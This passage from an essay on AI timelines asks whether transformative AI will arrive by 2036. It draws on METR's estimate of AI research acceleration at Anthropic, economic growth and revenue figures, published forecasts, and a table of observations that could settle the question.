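People who think Cotra's requirements are too high need to show that models are getting better at long, unfamiliar work faster than training costs are rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind. It estimated that the company's recent progress was about 1.9 times its earlier pace, with little of the gain due to faster growth in computation.

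For a rough calculation, suppose capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and that effective compute used to grow 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude. Progress at 1.9 times that pace would require 1.96 orders of magnitude a year. If physical computation still contributes 0.56 of these, algorithms and data must contribute the other 1.4, a 25-fold gain each year instead of a threefold one. At 1.3 times the earlier pace, the low end of METR's range, algorithms and data must contribute a sixfold gain.

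There are good reasons not to use METR's 25-fold estimate in a forecast for 2036. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the estimate applies to "well specified tasks". It also depends on three unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump and otherwise no change of pace. Outside researchers will be able to check this once Anthropic releases those models.

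Performance on well-specified tasks may still be evidence about longer projects. Cotra, who now works at METR, gives a reason in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a March 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She argues that very long tasks are easier to divide than short ones. Several people couldn't usefully split the debugging of one failed test, and the parts of an eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, keep affecting each other. But a month-long project usually has pieces that different people can do in parallel, and a project that takes years almost always does.

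If this is right, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any length. Some copies would assign the work as managers, others would do it, and all would keep detailed records. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. She still thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, partly because it is practical for AI agents to keep far more detailed records than people do.

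Researchers could give a team of agents a six-month project in an unfamiliar field and compare the result with a human team's. This would probably be a better test than another increase in METR's time horizon. If the agents succeeded without a large amount of long-horizon training, that would be strong evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

Success on long tasks that a computer can check would be much weaker evidence. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) predicts that by the end of 2026 models will complete half of such tasks, even when they would take a person years or decades. But it puts the chance that AI will fully automate its own research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. So a person can accept time horizons of several years on checkable software and still expect AI research to need people for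 some time.

### What would count against 2036

The clearest evidence for the doubters would be a plateau, meaning that developers keep increasing computation but their models stop improving. OpenAI has published a measure that could reveal one. According to Zvi, in *AI #197*, the company released figures for the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed them as a way to follow progress. (A base model is one that has only learned to predict text.) Perplexity is

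**e^(average of −ln p),**

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it always gives the right token a probability of one eighth, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options.

Perplexity can't fall forever, because no model can predict text perfectly. A flattening curve is therefore evidence of a plateau only if it flattens earlier than expected from smaller training runs. Developers could also keep improving models through reinforcement learning after perplexity stopped falling, so a convincing plateau would have to appear in both perplexity and performance on difficult work.

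Gary Marcus bases his doubts on reliability. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's best-known results require a model to succeed only half the time. METR's formula shows how much this matters. If the steepness of its curve, b, is 0.9, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success has the following horizons at higher standards:

- about 2.6 hours at 80% success
- about 27 minutes at 95%
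- about 4 minutes at 99%.

This is a large reduction, but it delays progress by only a few years if b stays the same, because the horizons at every success rate then grow equally fast. Getting from 4 minutes to 12 hours takes a little over seven doublings, which is about two and a half years if the horizon doubles every four months and just over four years if it doubles every seven. To rule out 2036 on these grounds, Marcus would need evidence that the 99% horizon is growing much more slowly than the 50% one.

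He also suspects that much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters and verification programs rather than from larger models. That would be evidence against the idea that scale alone is enough, but not necessarily against an early date, because tools are cheap compared with training. Karnofsky listed combining programming with training as one way transformative AI could need less computation than Cotra estimated.

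Finding a skill that doesn't improve with scale would weaken the argument more, particularly if research depends on that skill. Judgement about open-ended work is the most likely example. METR could test this by asking each new generation of models to design tests of AI systems, a task at which models have failed so far. If models still produced no useful tests after several tenfold increases in effective compute, the medium- and long-horizon anchors would deserve more weight.

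A fall in spending would delay transformative AI but might not by itself push it past 2036, because better algorithms could make up for much of the lost computation. Doubters therefore have a stronger case if they can show that algorithmic gains don't carry over to research and other long tasks.

### What the economy shows so far

World output still grows by about 3% a year, roughly the rate Cotra started from. For growth to rise smoothly to 30% by 2036, the growth rate itself would have to increase by 26% every year, reaching 6% in 2029 and 12% in 2032. One year at 6% would be weak evidence, since the world economy grew about that fast in 2021 as it recovered from the pandemic, but several such years without a recession beforehand would be new.

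AI's economic impact might not rise smoothly, but Cotra thought there would probably be some warning. She objected to the lifetime anchor partly because it implied that AI's yearly economic value would jump from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, with no intermediate stage. By the same reasoning, anyone who expects 30% economic growth in 2036 should expect unusually fast growth several years earlier.

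Revenue is rising much faster than output. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that she had expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of about $17 billion in December 2025, but the actual figure was $30.5 billion. Her median forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $105 billion by August.

That is still less than a tenth of 1% of world output, which is roughly $115 trillion. In an ordinary year, output grows by more than 30 times as much. If AI revenue grew 3.5-fold a year, slower than in 2026, it would reach $3.5 trillion by mid-2029. The increase in the final year would add about two percentage points to world growth if all of it were new output. Much of it would probably replace other spending, although customers may also gain more from AI than they pay for it.

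Self-reported productivity is a poor guide to output. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff put their productivity gain at twelvefold, double their estimate of a few months earlier and far above METR's 1.9-fold figure for the company's progress. The gap between reported productivity and actual progress may be larger at other firms, because most have less reason than an AI developer to reorganise around AI and fewer people who know how.

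Employment is also a weak test. In her 2020 report, Cotra thought that models trained on short tasks could automate, or make much more efficient, more than 5% of the work people did. She added that employment would probably fall by much less, because new technology creates new work. Machines have already taken over most of the labour people did in 1500, mainly farming, without leaving most people unemployed. Automating 5% of work would raise output once, by about 5%, if the people it freed found equally productive jobs. Spread over five years, that would add about one percentage point to annual growth. Models could therefore be very useful and still leave growth far below Cotra's threshold.

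In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses how long it might take for capable AI to become widely used. Companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they needed IT departments, security experts and special software. A sufficiently capable AI could do that work, starting the day after a company signed the contract, and could even plan the human staff's training. Alexander's main argument for a longer delay is regulation, which he considers a very strong argument.

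Factories may take longer to automate than offices. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen. They discuss the shortcomings of today's humanoid robots and the practical knowledge that workers have never written down. Growth of 30% a year wouldn't require an economy that runs without people, but it would require building factories, power stations and houses much faster than we do now.

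### Current forecasts and what they predict

Forecasters have often changed their minds. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts became sceptical of early dates for AGI during 2025, then suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, in early 2026.

In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecast only slightly in August. It also added revenue and the speed-up of software engineers as evidence, because nobody knew what time horizon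 an automated coder would need.

After METR's November report, the group's forecasts moved much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The main reason was METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. By that estimate, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9-fold pace, a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the new figure. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July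 2027 to mid-2028.

Discarding nearly all of a model's simulated futures is risky because the few that remain may have the right speed-up for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about why their model had failed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with AI 2027, the group's scenario for a very fast takeoff, and found that measured quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this figure to 75%. Yet by the November estimate, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam points out that the length of tasks in OpenAI's own research that its agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario predicts.

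In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly below 50%. Cotra's view moved. In January 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, and called this much more likely within three to five years. After reading METR's report, she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (two years of progress in one).

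Toby Ord disagrees with these forecasts of short timelines in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July, four months before METR's report. He thinks transformative AI is probably a decade away. The mistakes he lists include assuming that inputs will keep growing at the same rate, that all capabilities will arrive together, and that people who use the same words are forecasting the same thing.

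Cotra warns on Planned Obsolescence that when somebody expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can double or triple the median forecast. For example, she counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace. Lifland and colleagues ask whether a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without any AI. A company could prefer the AI researchers and still progress twice as fast with both as with AI alone, so the second milestone could arrive well before the first.

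The effect can be even larger in surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of 2,778 researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

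The next table gives a probability for 2036 only where the forecast supports one.

| Forecast | Event | Stated forecast | Implied for 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown | At least 35–65% |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 | At least that |
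| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 35% by 2036 | 35% |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | Probably a decade away | No exact figure |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | About 28%, on a straight line |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 10% by 2037 | Just under 10% |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI | At least 10% by 2036 | At least 10% |
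| Superforecasters, 2022 | World growth above 15% a year | 2.75% by 2100 | At most 2.75% |

The table omits one forecast because its starting date matters. In an essay for Epoch AI, a researcher gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, which implies less than a 50% chance by 2036.

The highest figures are for AI capabilities, and the lowest is for economic growth. Someone could, without contradiction, give a 60% chance to AI that can do all white-collar work by 2036 and a 10% chance to 30% growth by then, but they would have to believe that the economy will usually take years to change once such AI exists.

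Several of these people have ties to the organisations that produce the evidence. Cotra works at METR, and Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* notes. They therefore have better information than most forecasters, but readers can't check all of it.

### Observations that would separate the two views

Forecasters have attached dates to some useful tests. For example, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* lists parts of its author's work and estimates when AI will do each on its first try. When the author had Claude Code rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model, the result worked but had too many errors and missing parts to be usable.

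The forecasters named in the table chose the first six thresholds. The last five follow from the definition of transformative AI and from the dates when affordable computation would reach the anchors.

| Measure | Threshold | Date | What the result would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169, Cotra's median | End of 2026 | A much higher score slightly favours 2036, a much lower one the doubters |
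| Rebuilding the economic model's website | Success on the first try; Epoch AI gives 50% | Late 2027 | Success slightly favours 2036 |
| A superhuman AI researcher | An AI company would choose AI alone over the best people alone | End of 2027 | Arrival strongly favours 2036; absence mainly counts against Lifland and colleagues |
| Analysing data and writing a publishable article | Success on the first try, after the usual comments; Epoch AI gives 50% | Early 2029 | Failure favours the doubters |
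| A paper in a top theoretical journal or conference | AI writes it from scratch, which Cotra didn't expect in 2026 | 2028 | Success favours 2036 |
| Full automation of AI research | Redwood Research gives just under 30% | End of 2028 | Arrival strongly favours 2036 |
| Perplexity and difficult work | Neither improves over a hundredfold increase in effective compute | 2029 | A plateau strongly favours the doubters |
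| Six-month projects in unfamiliar fields | Agents match a human team without much long-horizon training | 2030 | Success favours small training runs, repeated failure longer horizons |
| Effective compute | 10^32, with no unusual economic growth two years later | 2030 | Counts against the short-horizon anchor |
| Largest cloud companies' capital spending | Falls two years in a row | 2030 | Favours the doubters, unless algorithms speed up |
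| World economic growth | At least 6% for two years in a row, without a recession beforehand | 2031 | Strongly favours 2036 |

A test is most useful if the two sides expect different results. Suppose that fast growth by 2031 has a 60% chance if transformative AI arrives by 2036 and only a 5% chance if it doesn't. If the growth appears, someone who gave transformative AI by 2036 a 10% chance should raise that to 57%, and someone who gave it 50% should raise that to 92%. If the growth doesn't appear, their estimates should fall to about 4% and 30%. Results from the Epoch Capabilities Index will be available much sooner, but both sides already expect it to keep rising, so an ordinary increase should hardly change anyone's estimate.
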